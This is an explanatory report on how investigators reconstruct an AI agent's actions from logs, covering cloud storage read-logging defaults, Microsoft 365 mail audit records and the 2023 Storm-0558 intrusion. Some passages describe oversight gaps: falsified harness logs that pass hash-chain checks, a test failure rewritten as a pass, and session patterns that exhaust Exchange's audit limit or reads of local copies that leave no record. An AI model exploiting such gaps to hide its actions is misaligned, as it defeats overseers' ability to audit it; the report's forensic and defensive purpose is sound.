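# AI agent actions that leave no external record

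## How investigators reconstruct an agent's actions, and where the records run out

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task on its own, deciding which steps to take and using other software to take them. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Agents in ordinary commercial use read files, query databases, run commands and send email.

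When an AI agent does damage, or is suspected of it, an investigator has to work out what it did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents inside companies, describes a security team trying to find out which documents an agent read and which messages it sent, using incomplete logs scattered across several systems. Two kinds of evidence can help: agent-side logs and environment-side records. An agent-side log is kept by the agent or the software running it, and includes the transcript of the model's reasoning, its requests and the results. An environment-side record comes from a system that the agent acted on or passed through, such as a storage provider or a mail server. If that system belongs to an outside organisation, that organisation is called the counterparty.

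### The path of a tool call

A language model produces text and nothing else. A second program, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. A single action, or tool call, travels like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the work so far and a list of available tools. Many models run on the servers of the company that sells access to them, and that company can keep a copy of the exchange.
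2. The model returns a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its arguments, for instance "read file" and a file path. Both the model provider and the harness can record it.
3. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and carries it out. At this point it normally writes an entry in the agent-side log.
4. The operating system of the local machine starts a process, opens a file or opens a network connection. The operating system can record this, and so can security software on the machine.
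5. If the request goes to an outside service, it crosses the operator's network and then the internet. A firewall can note the time, the destination and the amount of data, though encryption usually hides the content.
6. The outside service checks the credential that came with the request, performs the operation and returns a result. It can record the account, the network address, the time and the operation.

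The harness adds the result to the text it sends the model next, and the loop starts again.

These vantage points differ in what they can prove. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran coding agents in a sandbox that kept its own records, outside the harness, of the traffic between harness and model, the processes started and the files changed. In one experiment, they inserted a small program that rewrote the output of a failing software test as a pass before it reached the model or the agent-side log. The record of model traffic therefore also showed a pass. The process record held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to rewrite. A model provider's copy is therefore good evidence of what the model requested and received, but investigators need a record made at the machine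 to establish what happened there.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

The agent-side log is usually the richest source, so investigators start there when they have it. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine, by comparing disk images taken before and after each action. OpenClaw's session transcripts record every tool call with its arguments, result, error flag and time. An investigator can often use such a transcript to trace an action back to the request that prompted it.

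The log may no longer exist. OpenClaw also writes runtime logs, which help show when entries have been removed from a transcript, but it deletes any older than 24 hours. It never stores the full text that the model received at each step. The log may also be inaccessible to an injured outsider, because the operator holds it. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for gathering evidence about groups of agents, objects that "the record is produced by the suspects". When agents from several organisations work together, no party holds the whole record.

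A surviving log can look complete when it isn't. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one similar reason occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The rejected calls never ran, but the log is missing the evidence that the model attempted them.

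The log can also be false. The same researchers gave another harness, aider, a hash chain, in which each log entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before so that later edits can be detected. They then made aider falsify its log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times. A hash chain provides integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered the entries since the harness wrote them. Sealing a log this way can't increase its coverage, the share of relevant actions it records.

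Careful reading misses many altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, the model that best told altered records from clean ones noticed 49% of the alterations, and a human panel noticed 37%. In a later test, a mechanical comparison with the outside ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. This is a strong argument for environment-side records, but it has major limits. The researchers built their ledger in advance, for tasks of at most seven minutes, and assumed that whoever ran the sandbox was honest. After a real incident, an investigator has to assemble something similar from whatever records the storage provider, the mail system and the network happened to keep.

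### One task and the records it leaves

In a fictional case, an account manager at a small firm asks an agent on a work laptop to prepare a renewal offer. The agent reads the customer's file in cloud storage and searches the manager's mailbox for earlier correspondence. It writes notes to a temporary file, which it later deletes. It then calls a small outside service to convert the price into the customer's currency and emails the offer. Three months later, the customer complains that a competitor knows its contract terms. By then, the firm has replaced the laptop and lost the agent-side log stored on it.

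*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar situation, in which an agent's email turns out to have disclosed too much, and argues that with most deployed systems nobody could say with confidence what happened. In the fictional case, whether anyone could say what happened with confidence depends on the step.

| Step | Who else could record it | What common defaults leave |
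|---|---|---|
| Read the customer file | The cloud storage provider | No entry for the read on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage |
| Search the mailbox | The mail provider | Depends on provider, licence and settings; any entry has an expiry date |
| Write the temporary file | The laptop's operating system or security software | Nothing outside the laptop |
| Call the currency service | The firm's network equipment; the service itself | At best a partial, short-lived trace of the connection; possibly nothing at the service |
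| Send the email | The firm's mail system; the recipient's mail system | A delivery record, and the message in the recipient's mailbox |

### The four gaps

Nobody logged the file read. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, records customers' activity through a service called CloudTrail. AWS's *Logging data events* states that CloudTrail by default leaves out operations on stored objects, including the one that retrieves a file. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes a similar default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis product. This logging is also opt-in for Google's servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The firm could have turned the logging on beforehand at extra cost, but investigators cannot recover an entry that was never written, however quickly they start.

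The mailbox search may have left an entry that has since expired. This depends on the retention period, which is how long the provider keeps a record before deleting it, and the detection delay, which is the time from the action until someone starts looking. If the mail provider keeps entries for 30 days, the customer's complaint comes two months too late. The same retention period would have been long enough if someone had noticed in the first week.

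Sampling can similarly leave an action out of a log that would otherwise have recorded it. Network equipment under heavy load often records only a fraction of the packets that pass. If it records one packet in N at random, a transfer of n packets leaves at least one trace with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. If N is 1,000, a ten-packet request to the currency service has about a 1% chance of being recorded, while a download of 10,000 packets is almost certain to leave a trace. Sampled records are therefore reasonable evidence of whether bulk copying happened, but poor evidence of whether an agent sent a single short request, which could still carry a customer's name and price.

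The temporary file is a local side effect, meaning a change or a read confined to the machine on which the agent runs. No counterparty was involved, so no one else has a record of it. The evidence is on the same disk as the agent-side log, so losing the disk means losing both. Gruber and Hilgert found nearly all of OpenClaw's data in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. While the disk survives, investigators can even restore parts of a deleted file from the transcript, since it contains what the agent wrote.

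That leaves the currency service, which received a request but may not have logged it. A small operator may never have set up logging, or may discard the data because it promised its customers it would. This resembles the unlogged file read, except that another company decided not to keep a record. The firm can change the settings on its own storage, but it cannot make another company keep records. If that company says it has none, the firm can do little to check.

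### Records that exist but do not identify the agent

The email is the best documented of the five steps, but investigators may still be unable to tell who sent it. The delivery record establishes that the message went out, when, and to what address. It names the account manager as the sender because the agent used the account manager's credentials, so it doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent the message. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's request in a form indistinguishable from the user's own.

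Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguish a missing record from a record that can't be tied to one actor. Their constructed example is a firm whose policy requires human approval for certain emails. In one variant, the firm loses an hour of its approval log during a storage migration. Nobody can then tell whether a person approved an email sent in that hour, and the lack of a logged approval is not evidence that nobody did. An investigator would look for another copy of the log or another witness to the event. In another variant, the mail gateway, the server that all outgoing mail must pass through, shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent-side log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Here the investigator knows the email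 was sent and looks for something that ties it to one actor, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway.

Reconstruction is even harder for a counterparty. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that an affected service can observe the harmful actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but that none of these identifies the company whose model was running or the customer who was running it. The paper acknowledges that human attackers pose the same difficulty. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a credential with separate identifiers for the person and the agent, which would partly solve the problem by letting the service log both.

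Even the agent-side log can show the wrong source for an instruction. When an OpenClaw agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second agent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a user. Gruber and Hilgert had to check the first agent's records to see that no person had typed them.

### Why reads go unrecorded, and why that matters for agents

In the fictional case, the customer mainly wants to know who saw the contract terms, and the step most relevant to that question, the read, was not logged. Systems commonly log changes but not reads. Google Cloud always logs changes to the configuration of a customer's systems, and customers cannot turn that off. It does not always log access to the data itself because, it says, this can generate large amounts of log data, for which the customer may have to pay. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*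 warns that a busy storage area can produce thousands of log entries in a short time. Privacy is another reason not to log reads, since the log would show what people looked at. Google Cloud writes no audit entries for publicly accessible resources and says this protects the people who use them.

Default logging at these companies can omit writes as well as reads. AWS puts uploading and deleting a stored file in the same unlogged class as retrieving one, so under the default, CloudTrail would have no entry for an agent that overwrote the customer file or for one that only read it. An overwritten file is itself evidence, however, as is a sent email. Read-only access retrieves data without changing anything in the system that holds it, so if the log has no entry, nothing in the file will show that anyone opened it.

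The share of an agent's actions that leave no external record depends on the work. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of runs by agents developing scientific ideas, reports that reading and retrieval made up 87.7% of tool calls, and writing and editing 9.5%. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that in several data-analysis and programming set-ups, reading and exploring started at roughly 60–80% of calls and fell close to zero by the last quarter of the run.

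Reading and changing look more evenly balanced in everyday programming. *SWE-chat* (2026) counted almost two million tool calls from real users' coding sessions. Of these, about 23% used dedicated tools for reading and searching, and about 16% used dedicated tools for editing and writing. Much of the remainder consisted of shell commands, typed instructions to the operating system that can do either. The claim that agents read far more than they change is well supported for research tasks but only weakly supported for coding. Even at 23%, reads are too large a share of the work for an investigator to treat their absence from the record as minor.

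Where no log exists, a person who approves each step could serve as a witness, but often no one approves an agent's reads. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default does not need permission to read anything in the directory where it starts, but must ask before it modifies code or systems.

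## Reading files in cloud storage: access that is not logged by default

In the fictional case, nobody logged the agent's read of the customer file. Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, is the clearest example of how that happens.

### Management events and data events

S3 stores files, which AWS calls objects, in containers called buckets. CloudTrail sorts requests to S3 into two classes. Management events concern the bucket as a whole, such as creating it, deleting it or changing its access policy. Data events concern the objects inside it, and include GetObject, which retrieves a file.

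CloudTrail logs management events by default but not data events, which include reads of S3 objects, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Customers can view the last 90 days of management events for free in the console's Event history. Data events never appear there, even if a customer pays to log them. To record reads, a customer has to create a trail, which delivers log entries to a bucket they choose, and explicitly add S3 objects to it.

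CloudTrail logs some read-only requests by default, because its default logging covers requests about buckets but not requests for the files in them. The examples in AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* include ListBuckets, which returns the names of an account's buckets, and GetBucketVersioning, which returns a bucket's versioning setting. An investigator can therefore often see that someone used a credential to look around an account, but not whether they then opened a file.

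A trail that records data events may still omit reads. Under the set-up instructions in AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security advice, the customer can choose to log read events, write events or both for each bucket. An investigator who finds uploads in the log but no GetObject entries has to check the trail's settings for that period before concluding that nobody read anything.

### What the missing entry would have held

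AWS publishes a sample GetObject entry for S3 Tables, a version of S3 for tabular data. It contains:

- the identity behind the request, including the account, the user name and the ID of the access key
- the time
- the operation and the AWS region
- the network address that the request came from
- the user agent, a short text in which the calling program identifies itself
- the name of the object

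Some of these fields are better evidence than others. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the time comes from the AWS machine that handled the request, so a wrong clock on the agent's machine does not affect it. The access key ID shows which credential to revoke. The user agent is only a hint, because the calling program can set it to any text.

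If the firm had logged data events, it could have listed every credential used to open the contract file in the three months before the complaint. The customer needs that list to cover colleagues and other software as well as the agent, because the leak may have had nothing to do with the agent. The list would not distinguish the agent from the account manager whose credentials it used, unless they used programs with different user-agent strings.

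Without data events, the investigator has to work from permissions. The bucket policies show which files the credential could have opened, and management events show whether anyone changed those policies in the meantime. This gives only an upper limit on what someone read. That limit may be every file in the account, and they may have read nothing, so a firm that wants to warn the affected customers can't tell which ones they are.

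### Two investigations of leaked credentials

Practitioners ran into this gap well before AI agents were common. In *AWS CloudTrail*, a post on the blog cloudonaut, Wittig (2019) described investigating a breach in which AWS credentials had leaked. The CloudTrail logs showed that nobody had used the credentials to change the customer's cloud infrastructure, but not whether anyone had used them to download sensitive data from S3, because the trail did not capture data events.

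A 2021 investigation reconstructed much of an attack but missed the file reads. In *CloudTrail Data Events*, an engineer at the cloud consultancy tecRacer describes how a monitoring alert led the team to a network address belonging to a commercial VPN provider. CloudTrail showed that someone at this address had scanned the account for further passwords and keys. The load balancer, which receives web traffic and passes it to the application, had logged only one request from the address, and that request had succeeded immediately. The team thought this looked too lucky, so they searched the logs for related traffic. They found an earlier burst of requests through Tor, an anonymity network, in which the attacker had tried different ways of injecting code.

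The team could then explain how the attacker broke in. The attacker had used Tor to find a flaw in the application, then switched to the VPN and exploited the flaw in a single request that extracted access keys stored on the system. The team also established that the attacker had access to every S3 bucket in the account, but it could not check what the attacker had downloaded.

Neither case involved an AI agent. AWS has not changed the default since then, and its 2026 documentation still describes trails that omit data events unless the customer adds them. AWS now advises customers to log data events for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, as Wittig and tecRacer also recommended. The same investigations would reach the same result today for a customer who had not followed that advice.

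### Newer storage and access between companies

For a time, customers could not use CloudTrail to log reads from S3 Express One Zone, a faster type of S3 storage. AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024) announced in July of that year that they could. This logging is also off by default, and customers must set it up with advanced event selectors, a more detailed kind of filter. A trail that uses only the older, basic selectors will not record these reads. In September 2025, the edition of AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* for its China regions still listed the feature as unsupported.

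When one company's agent reads another company's files, both companies can receive the log entry. If an agent running under company B's AWS account retrieves an object from company A's bucket, and both companies have enabled data event logging, CloudTrail delivers the entry to B as the requester and to A as the bucket's owner. A receives it even if a third account owns the object. When AWS refuses a request, it redacts or omits some entries.

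This helps a counterparty, because A can examine its own copy without asking B. For an auditor of B, B's copy is weaker evidence than it may seem. AWS writes the entries, and CloudTrail offers digital signatures or hashes that reveal later edits, but B decides whether its trail records reads at all.

Which accounts receive a log entry also depends on the credential the agent used. If it used a leaked key that belonged to A's own account, A is both the requester and the owner, so B's account receives no entry. B would have to reconstruct the access from the agent-side log and its own network records, or ask A.

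### Server access logs

S3 has a second logging system, server access logging, which bucket owners must also turn on themselves. It records each request to a bucket, with some details that CloudTrail lacks, such as the size of the object. An investigator can compare that size with the number of bytes sent to see whether someone downloaded all or part of the file. The logs also include requests with invalid credentials, which CloudTrail omits, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*. They could show an agent trying keys that did not work.

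AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* describes the delivery of server access logs as best-effort. Most entries arrive within a few hours, but some may arrive much later or not at all, and the log is not meant as "a complete accounting of all requests". AWS adds that it rarely loses entries.

Yelp collects terabytes of these logs a day. Its *S3 server access logs at scale* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.001% of entries arrived more than a couple of days late, though some took nine days. This percentage covers only the entries that arrived, so it can't show how many never did.

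Lost log entries matter less as the number of reads grows. If S3 loses each entry independently with probability p, the chance that k reads leave no entry is pᵏ. If p is 1 in 1,000, which is probably far too pessimistic, the chance that three reads all go unrecorded is one in a billion. The absence of log entries is therefore very good evidence against bulk copying and fairly good evidence against a single read.

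The assumption that log entries are lost independently can fail, since one fault could lose a whole batch. AWS also warns that it may log only some requests in the hour after an owner turns logging on. Yelp makes a similar assumption when it uses the logs to find files that nobody needs. It decides folder by folder, because a folder whose files are in use is very unlikely to lose all its entries.

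An investigator can also overlook log entries that did arrive. The requester controls the text of several fields, including the user agent, and S3 writes that text into the log without clearly marking where it begins and ends. A stray quotation mark can stop a log-reading program from recognising the line, and Yelp found real attack traffic that did this. In Yelp's set-up, such a line appeared as an empty row, which a hurried reader might skip. Yelp changed its program to always extract the first seven fields, which the requester cannot tamper with, even when it can't read the rest.

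### Storage metrics and bills

Storage providers also keep running totals of traffic, which may exist even when there is no log of individual requests. For example, Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists metrics that the company's Azure cloud collects automatically for each storage account. They include the number of requests and the volume of data sent out each minute, broken down by operation and credential type. The metrics do not identify the file or the caller.

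Totals like these can rule out some actions. If 3 GB left a storage account during the hour an agent had access, the agent did not copy a 40 GB database in full. The total includes traffic within Azure, so it is an upper limit on how much data left Azure. The metrics also break requests down by type of credential. One type is the shared access signature, a link that carries its own permission to access files. If such a link leaked and the metrics show no requests of that type, nobody used it.

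The same totals are almost useless for the contract file. A 200 KB document would be too small to notice in the ordinary traffic of a busy account. Even in a quiet account, the metrics would show only that someone had retrieved something, and the investigator would have to guess which file from the number of bytes.

Bills can be used to check other records. AWS says its usage reports may include requests missing from the server access logs. If the usage report counts 10,000 retrievals and the log holds 9,998 after duplicates are removed, the owner knows that two entries are missing but not which files they concerned. As with metrics, the owner can use data transfer charges to estimate the most data that could have been transferred, but only for the kinds of transfer the provider charges for.

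### Google Cloud and Azure

Like AWS, the other two large cloud providers log changes to the storage set-up automatically but log reads only if the customer turns that logging on. They differ in who receives the log entry and what it contains.

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Bucket-level requests | Changes to buckets and permissions | Changes to the storage account; traffic totals |
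| Needed to log reads | Data events on a trail, or server access logging | The "data read" type of Data Access log | The "StorageRead" category, through a diagnostic setting |
| Who receives the entry | Requester and bucket owner for data events, if each logs them | The project that holds the data | A destination chosen by the customer who sets up the logging |
| Who pays | Each account that logs the event | The project that holds the data | The customer who collects the logs |

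In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* said these logs were still off by default for everything except some BigQuery services. Once a customer turns them on, Google Cloud writes entries to the project that holds the data and may charge that project for the extra volume. If a company's agent reads a counterparty's files on Google Cloud, any entry would be only in the counterparty's project.

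Google's logs have some gaps even after a customer enables them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* explains that they do not cover public objects. CloudTrail data events, by contrast, include anonymous requests. Google's logs also omit the user's email address and network address for some downloads through a web browser. The basic permission for viewing logs does not cover Data Access logs in their default location, so an investigator with only that permission will not see them and could mistake a full log for an empty one.

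Google lets a program attach up to four custom labels to each request and copies them into the audit entry. A harness could label each read with the agent's name and the task number, which would let the firm distinguish the agent's reads from the account manager's. However, the harness supplies the labels, so they are only as trustworthy as the agent-side log. If the harness omitted them, the agent would look like an ordinary user.

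On Azure, customers must create a separate diagnostic setting for each resource they want to log, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*. A firm can easily have full logs for one storage account and none for another it created later. Each log entry gives the time, the caller's network address, the file's path and, for some types of sign-in, the ID of the application that made the request. That ID can distinguish an agent from a person if the firm registers the agent as a separate application. If the agent uses the storage account's master key instead, the entry identifies only the key.

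### What it costs to log reads

AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events it delivers to S3, the same price Wittig quoted in 2019. If all of the almost two million tool calls in the SWE-chat collection had been reads from S3, logging them would have cost about $2. For a bucket that receives a billion reads a day, logging them would cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Storing the logs adds relatively little to the cost of recording the events. AWS reports that compressed CloudTrail logs typically expand five to ten times when unpacked. Assuming an entry takes up 2 KB before compression and storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, two million entries would cost one or two cents a month to keep. A billion entries a day would add 200 to 400 GB daily. After a year of keeping everything, storage would cost roughly $1,800 to $3,650 a month, compared with about $30,000 a month for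 the events themselves.

AWS charges again for a second trail that records the same events. Customers who want to search the entries in CloudWatch Logs, AWS's log analysis service, pay 25 cents per gigabyte for delivery and another 50 cents for ingestion, or about 14 cents per 100,000 entries at the assumed size. AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events for an extra 3 cents per 100,000 events. The summaries show trends such as how often people access the data, so they could not replace the individual entries in an investigation.

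An agent's reads add little to the total cost of logging. If a trail records all reads from a bucket, the owner pays for every one, whether it came from an agent, an employee or a website visitor. An agent might open 50 files in a bucket that serves images to millions of people, and the owner would have to log all of that traffic to be sure of recording those 50 reads.

Cost is a poor reason for a firm like the one in the fictional case to leave reads unlogged. If each of a hundred employees, together with their agents, made 10,000 reads a day, logging all million reads would cost $1 a day. Wittig suspected that AWS leaves data events off by default because it charges for them. This is plausible, since customers might object to a bill for something they hadn't asked for. But a price this low can't be what keeps a small firm from turning them on. tecRacer's explanation, that many AWS users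 don't know CloudTrail leaves reads out, is likelier.

Cost is a stronger objection for companies with very heavy traffic. A line in Yelp's server access logs is around 500 bytes long, so each terabyte holds roughly two billion requests, and logging those as data events would cost about $2,000. Yelp collects terabytes a day. It rejected data events as too expensive and chose server access logs, which AWS delivers to a bucket, charging only for storage. Yelp then reduced the storage by 85% by merging and compressing the files. The savings were a good reason to accept logs without guaranteed delivery, and Yelp still has a record that its engineers can use to list the buckets a compromised credential touched.

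The choice is hardest for a company whose software reads sensitive data billions of times, because logging those reads is expensive and the company has a strong need for the record. It can reduce the cost proportionally by limiting a trail to certain buckets or folders, but then it has to know beforehand which files will matter. The attacker in tecRacer's case spent much of the intrusion looking for passwords and keys in configuration settings, and a company might not consider a bucket of configuration files sensitive.

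## Reading mail and documents in Microsoft 365: from the 2023 email intrusion to Copilot

Amazon charges its storage customers for each read they log. Microsoft used to include the equivalent record for email, which shows which messages someone opened, only in its more expensive Microsoft 365 licences. Microsoft 365 is a subscription suite that combines Exchange Online email, SharePoint file storage and office software. Nearly all the victims of a 2023 espionage campaign lacked this record of opened messages because they had cheaper licences. An AI agent with the same access would have left the same traces as the human attackers.

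### The 2023 intrusion

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, the group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and took about 60,000 emails from State alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes how the group used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group had obtained the key and forged tokens with it, the digital passes that Exchange Online accepts as proof that a user has signed in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, it also worked for business and government mailboxes.

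The State Department's security team noticed unusual mailbox access on 15 June. The next day, an alert rule the team had written went off several times. The rule searched MailItemsAccessed, Exchange Online's record of access to emails, for applications that did not normally open the department's mailboxes. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint CISA and FBI advisory, confirms that an unexpected application ID revealed the intrusion. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed it.

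State had the MailItemsAccessed log because it paid for G5, a government licence with enhanced logging. Few if any of the other victims did. To detect the intrusion, State also needed its alert rule, which drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail because it was so large.

CISA later used its own tokens to reproduce how the group had downloaded email, and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. This is good evidence that the log's coverage was sound for customers who had it. Even so, State identified one of its 13 compromised accounts only by analysing a server that the attackers had been using.

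### What the other victims could not find out

Microsoft notified Commerce on 23 June and switched on the better logging, but this captured only new activity. Microsoft could not supply the earlier entries because it did not collect them for customers without the licence. It first reported that the attackers had taken Commerce's data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft shared some other logs and network addresses, but the Board found that Commerce could not fully assess the incident from them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also lacked enhanced logs from the UK victims, so it struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

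Microsoft was therefore the main source of evidence about an intrusion that began with its own key. For a customer investigating an agent, Microsoft's logs are an independent record because the customer does not write them, but that independence is lost when Microsoft's own conduct is in question.

Microsoft had published 15 May as the start of the intrusion, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days. State's report reached Microsoft on 16 June, so a 30-day log would have gone back only to mid-May, close to the published start. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

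### Licences and defaults since 2023

The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging by default, at no extra charge. Microsoft had already announced a change. According to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), Microsoft extended MailItemsAccessed to its mid-level E3 and G3 licences and raised the default retention period for standard customers from 90 to 180 days. CISA says the rollout ended in June 2024, but a Microsoft notice to administrators gave mid-September as the end of the standard release. Anyone investigating that summer's activity therefore has to check when a particular customer received the new records.

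In 2026, Microsoft describes MailItemsAccessed as part of its standard audit service, on by default for users with E3 or E5 licences. The gap that hurt Commerce has therefore closed for most large organisations. Several smaller gaps can still leave a mailbox without the record:

- **Business licences.** In January 2025, CISA reported that Microsoft 365 Business Basic, Standard and Premium gave customers access to auditing but did not turn it on by default. Microsoft planned to change this.
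- **Customised mailboxes.** Microsoft adds new event types automatically only to mailboxes that still use its default audit settings. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) describes a script that finds the other mailboxes and adds MailItemsAccessed to them.
- **Auditing switched off.** NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025), by a security company that investigates email intrusions, reports that the whole audit log was often off at its clients, although it should have been on by default since 2019.
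- **Searches.** A separate event records the words that someone typed into the mailbox search bar, but customers have to turn it on for each user. According to CISA, doing so takes the owner's activity in that mailbox out of Microsoft's default settings. An administrator who adds this log may therefore miss the next event type that Microsoft introduces.

Exchange Online used to write audit entries to each mailbox as well as to the organisation's unified audit log, but it stopped writing them to mailboxes on 1 March 2025, according to Microsoft's *Retirement of Search-MailboxAuditLog and New-MailboxAuditLogSearch Cmdlets by End of 2025* (2025). If the unified log was off when something happened after that date, an investigator won't find a copy of the entry in the mailbox.

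Licences still affect how long Microsoft keeps entries. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* gives 180 days for most Business Premium customers and a year for the main services under E5. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* attributes the earlier 90-day limit to the cost of storing and searching so many entries. It argues that 90 days was always too short, because attackers often spend months exploring a system before doing anything noticeable.

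In the fictional case, the customer complained three months after the agent searched the account manager's mailbox. With an E3 licence and default settings, the firm would still have entries for the messages the agent opened. But a small firm may well have a Business licence, in which case the entries would exist only if someone had turned auditing on. The search terms are probably lost either way. CISA lists only Outlook programs and Microsoft's Windows 10 mail app as sources of search events, so an agent that searched through a programming interface would probably not have created one.

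### What a MailItemsAccessed entry holds

An entry lists the mailbox, the user whose account opened it, the network address, the mail program, the session and the ID of the application that made the request. As with Azure's storage logs, the application ID distinguishes the agent's reads from the account manager's only if the agent runs as its own registered application, not through the manager's browser or mail program.

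The entry identifies each message by its internet message ID, a unique code that travels with the email, but doesn't include the subject line or text. An investigator can use the code to find the message in the mailbox and read it, or start with a few sensitive messages and search the log for their codes.

Exchange Online writes an entry when a program obtains a message, even if nothing indicates that anyone read it. Microsoft also intended the log to help "assert that a specific piece of mail data wasn't compromised", according to an earlier 2026 edition of the same guidance. A missing entry supports that assertion only if it means that nobody opened the message, and whether it does depends on how the program obtained its mail.

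### Opening messages and synchronising folders

Microsoft calls opening an individual message a bind. Binds include access through webmail, phone apps and the programming interfaces that agents commonly use. To keep the log manageable, Exchange Online combines all binds within two minutes into one entry, which lists every message and gives the total. NVISO's sample entry lists four messages, each with a code and a size but no time of its own, so an investigator could tell that an agent opened all four but not in which order.

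Exchange Online also omits repeat accesses from the log if the same program opens the same message again within an hour, in the same session and from the same address. This rarely matters for working out which messages someone obtained, but it does matter when an agent shares a person's session. If the account manager opened a contract email at 10:00 and the agent opened it in the same session at 10:30, the log would show only the manager's access.

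In a sync, by contrast, a desktop version of Outlook downloads whole folders to the computer, and Exchange Online records the folders but not the messages. If an attacker has synced a folder, Microsoft advises investigators to treat every message in it as compromised. NVISO illustrates this with a mock case in which two copies of Outlook had synced a company's finance mailbox. The version number in the log went down and then up again, which would not normally happen with a single copy. The second copy had downloaded the inbox, sent items, deleted items and junk mail, so the company had to assume that the attacker had all four folders.

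Once mail has synced, the computer can open it without contacting Microsoft, so Exchange Online doesn't record the access. An agent on the account manager's laptop could read Outlook's local copy, and the log would contain only the manager's routine syncs, which would look the same whether the agent had read every message or none. Reading the local copy is a local side effect, so any evidence of it would be on the laptop.

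### An agent that reads thousands of messages

According to the 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts*, if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 MailItemsAccessed entries in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online stops recording binds there for the next 24 hours. It still records syncs and other mailbox events. A field called IsThrottled marks the pause, and Microsoft advised investigators who find it to assume that all the mail in the mailbox was compromised. Fewer than 1% of mailboxes reached the limit.

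The limit applies to entries, not messages, and each entry can list many messages. An agent that opened 3,000 messages in an hour at a steady pace would leave about 30 entries, one for each two-minute interval, each listing around 100 messages. Even if it continued all day, it would leave only about 720 entries and stay below the limit, so an investigator could identify every message.

This holds only if the agent keeps the same connection. Exchange Online starts a separate entry whenever the session, network address or mail program changes, even within the same two minutes. If the agent's harness opened a new session for each message, 3,000 messages would create 3,000 entries. The mailbox would reach the limit after about 20 minutes, and the remaining 2,000 messages would go unrecorded. Any other message that the agent, the owner or an attacker opened during the rest of the 24-hour pause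 would also go unrecorded.

Less extreme set-ups could also reach the limit. Two connections that were both active in every interval would produce 60 entries an hour and pass 1,000 in just under 17 hours. An agent would need about 34 different combinations of session, address and program in every interval to pass the limit within an hour. A service that spreads its requests over many servers might do this even if nobody meant to avoid the log.

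| How the agent obtains 3,000 messages in an hour | Entries in the log | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|
| One steady connection | About 30 | Every message |
| A new session for each message | About 1,000, then a pause | The first 1,000 or so messages |
| Desktop Outlook synchronises the folder | Usually one for the folder | The folder, but not which messages the agent used |
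| The agent reads a copy already on the laptop | None | Nothing from Microsoft's log |

It is unclear whether the limit still applies. CISA described it in January 2025 and NVISO in October 2025, but Microsoft's 2026 guidance no longer mentions it. Microsoft may have lifted the limit or only stopped documenting it. Until a test settles this, investigators should keep checking the IsThrottled field, because the check takes one search and a missed pause could hide most of what an agent read.

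### What Copilot leaves behind

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for Microsoft 365. It can search a user's mail and files to answer a question, and customers can build their own agents on top of it. When someone uses Copilot, Microsoft automatically creates a record of the interaction if the organisation has auditing turned on.

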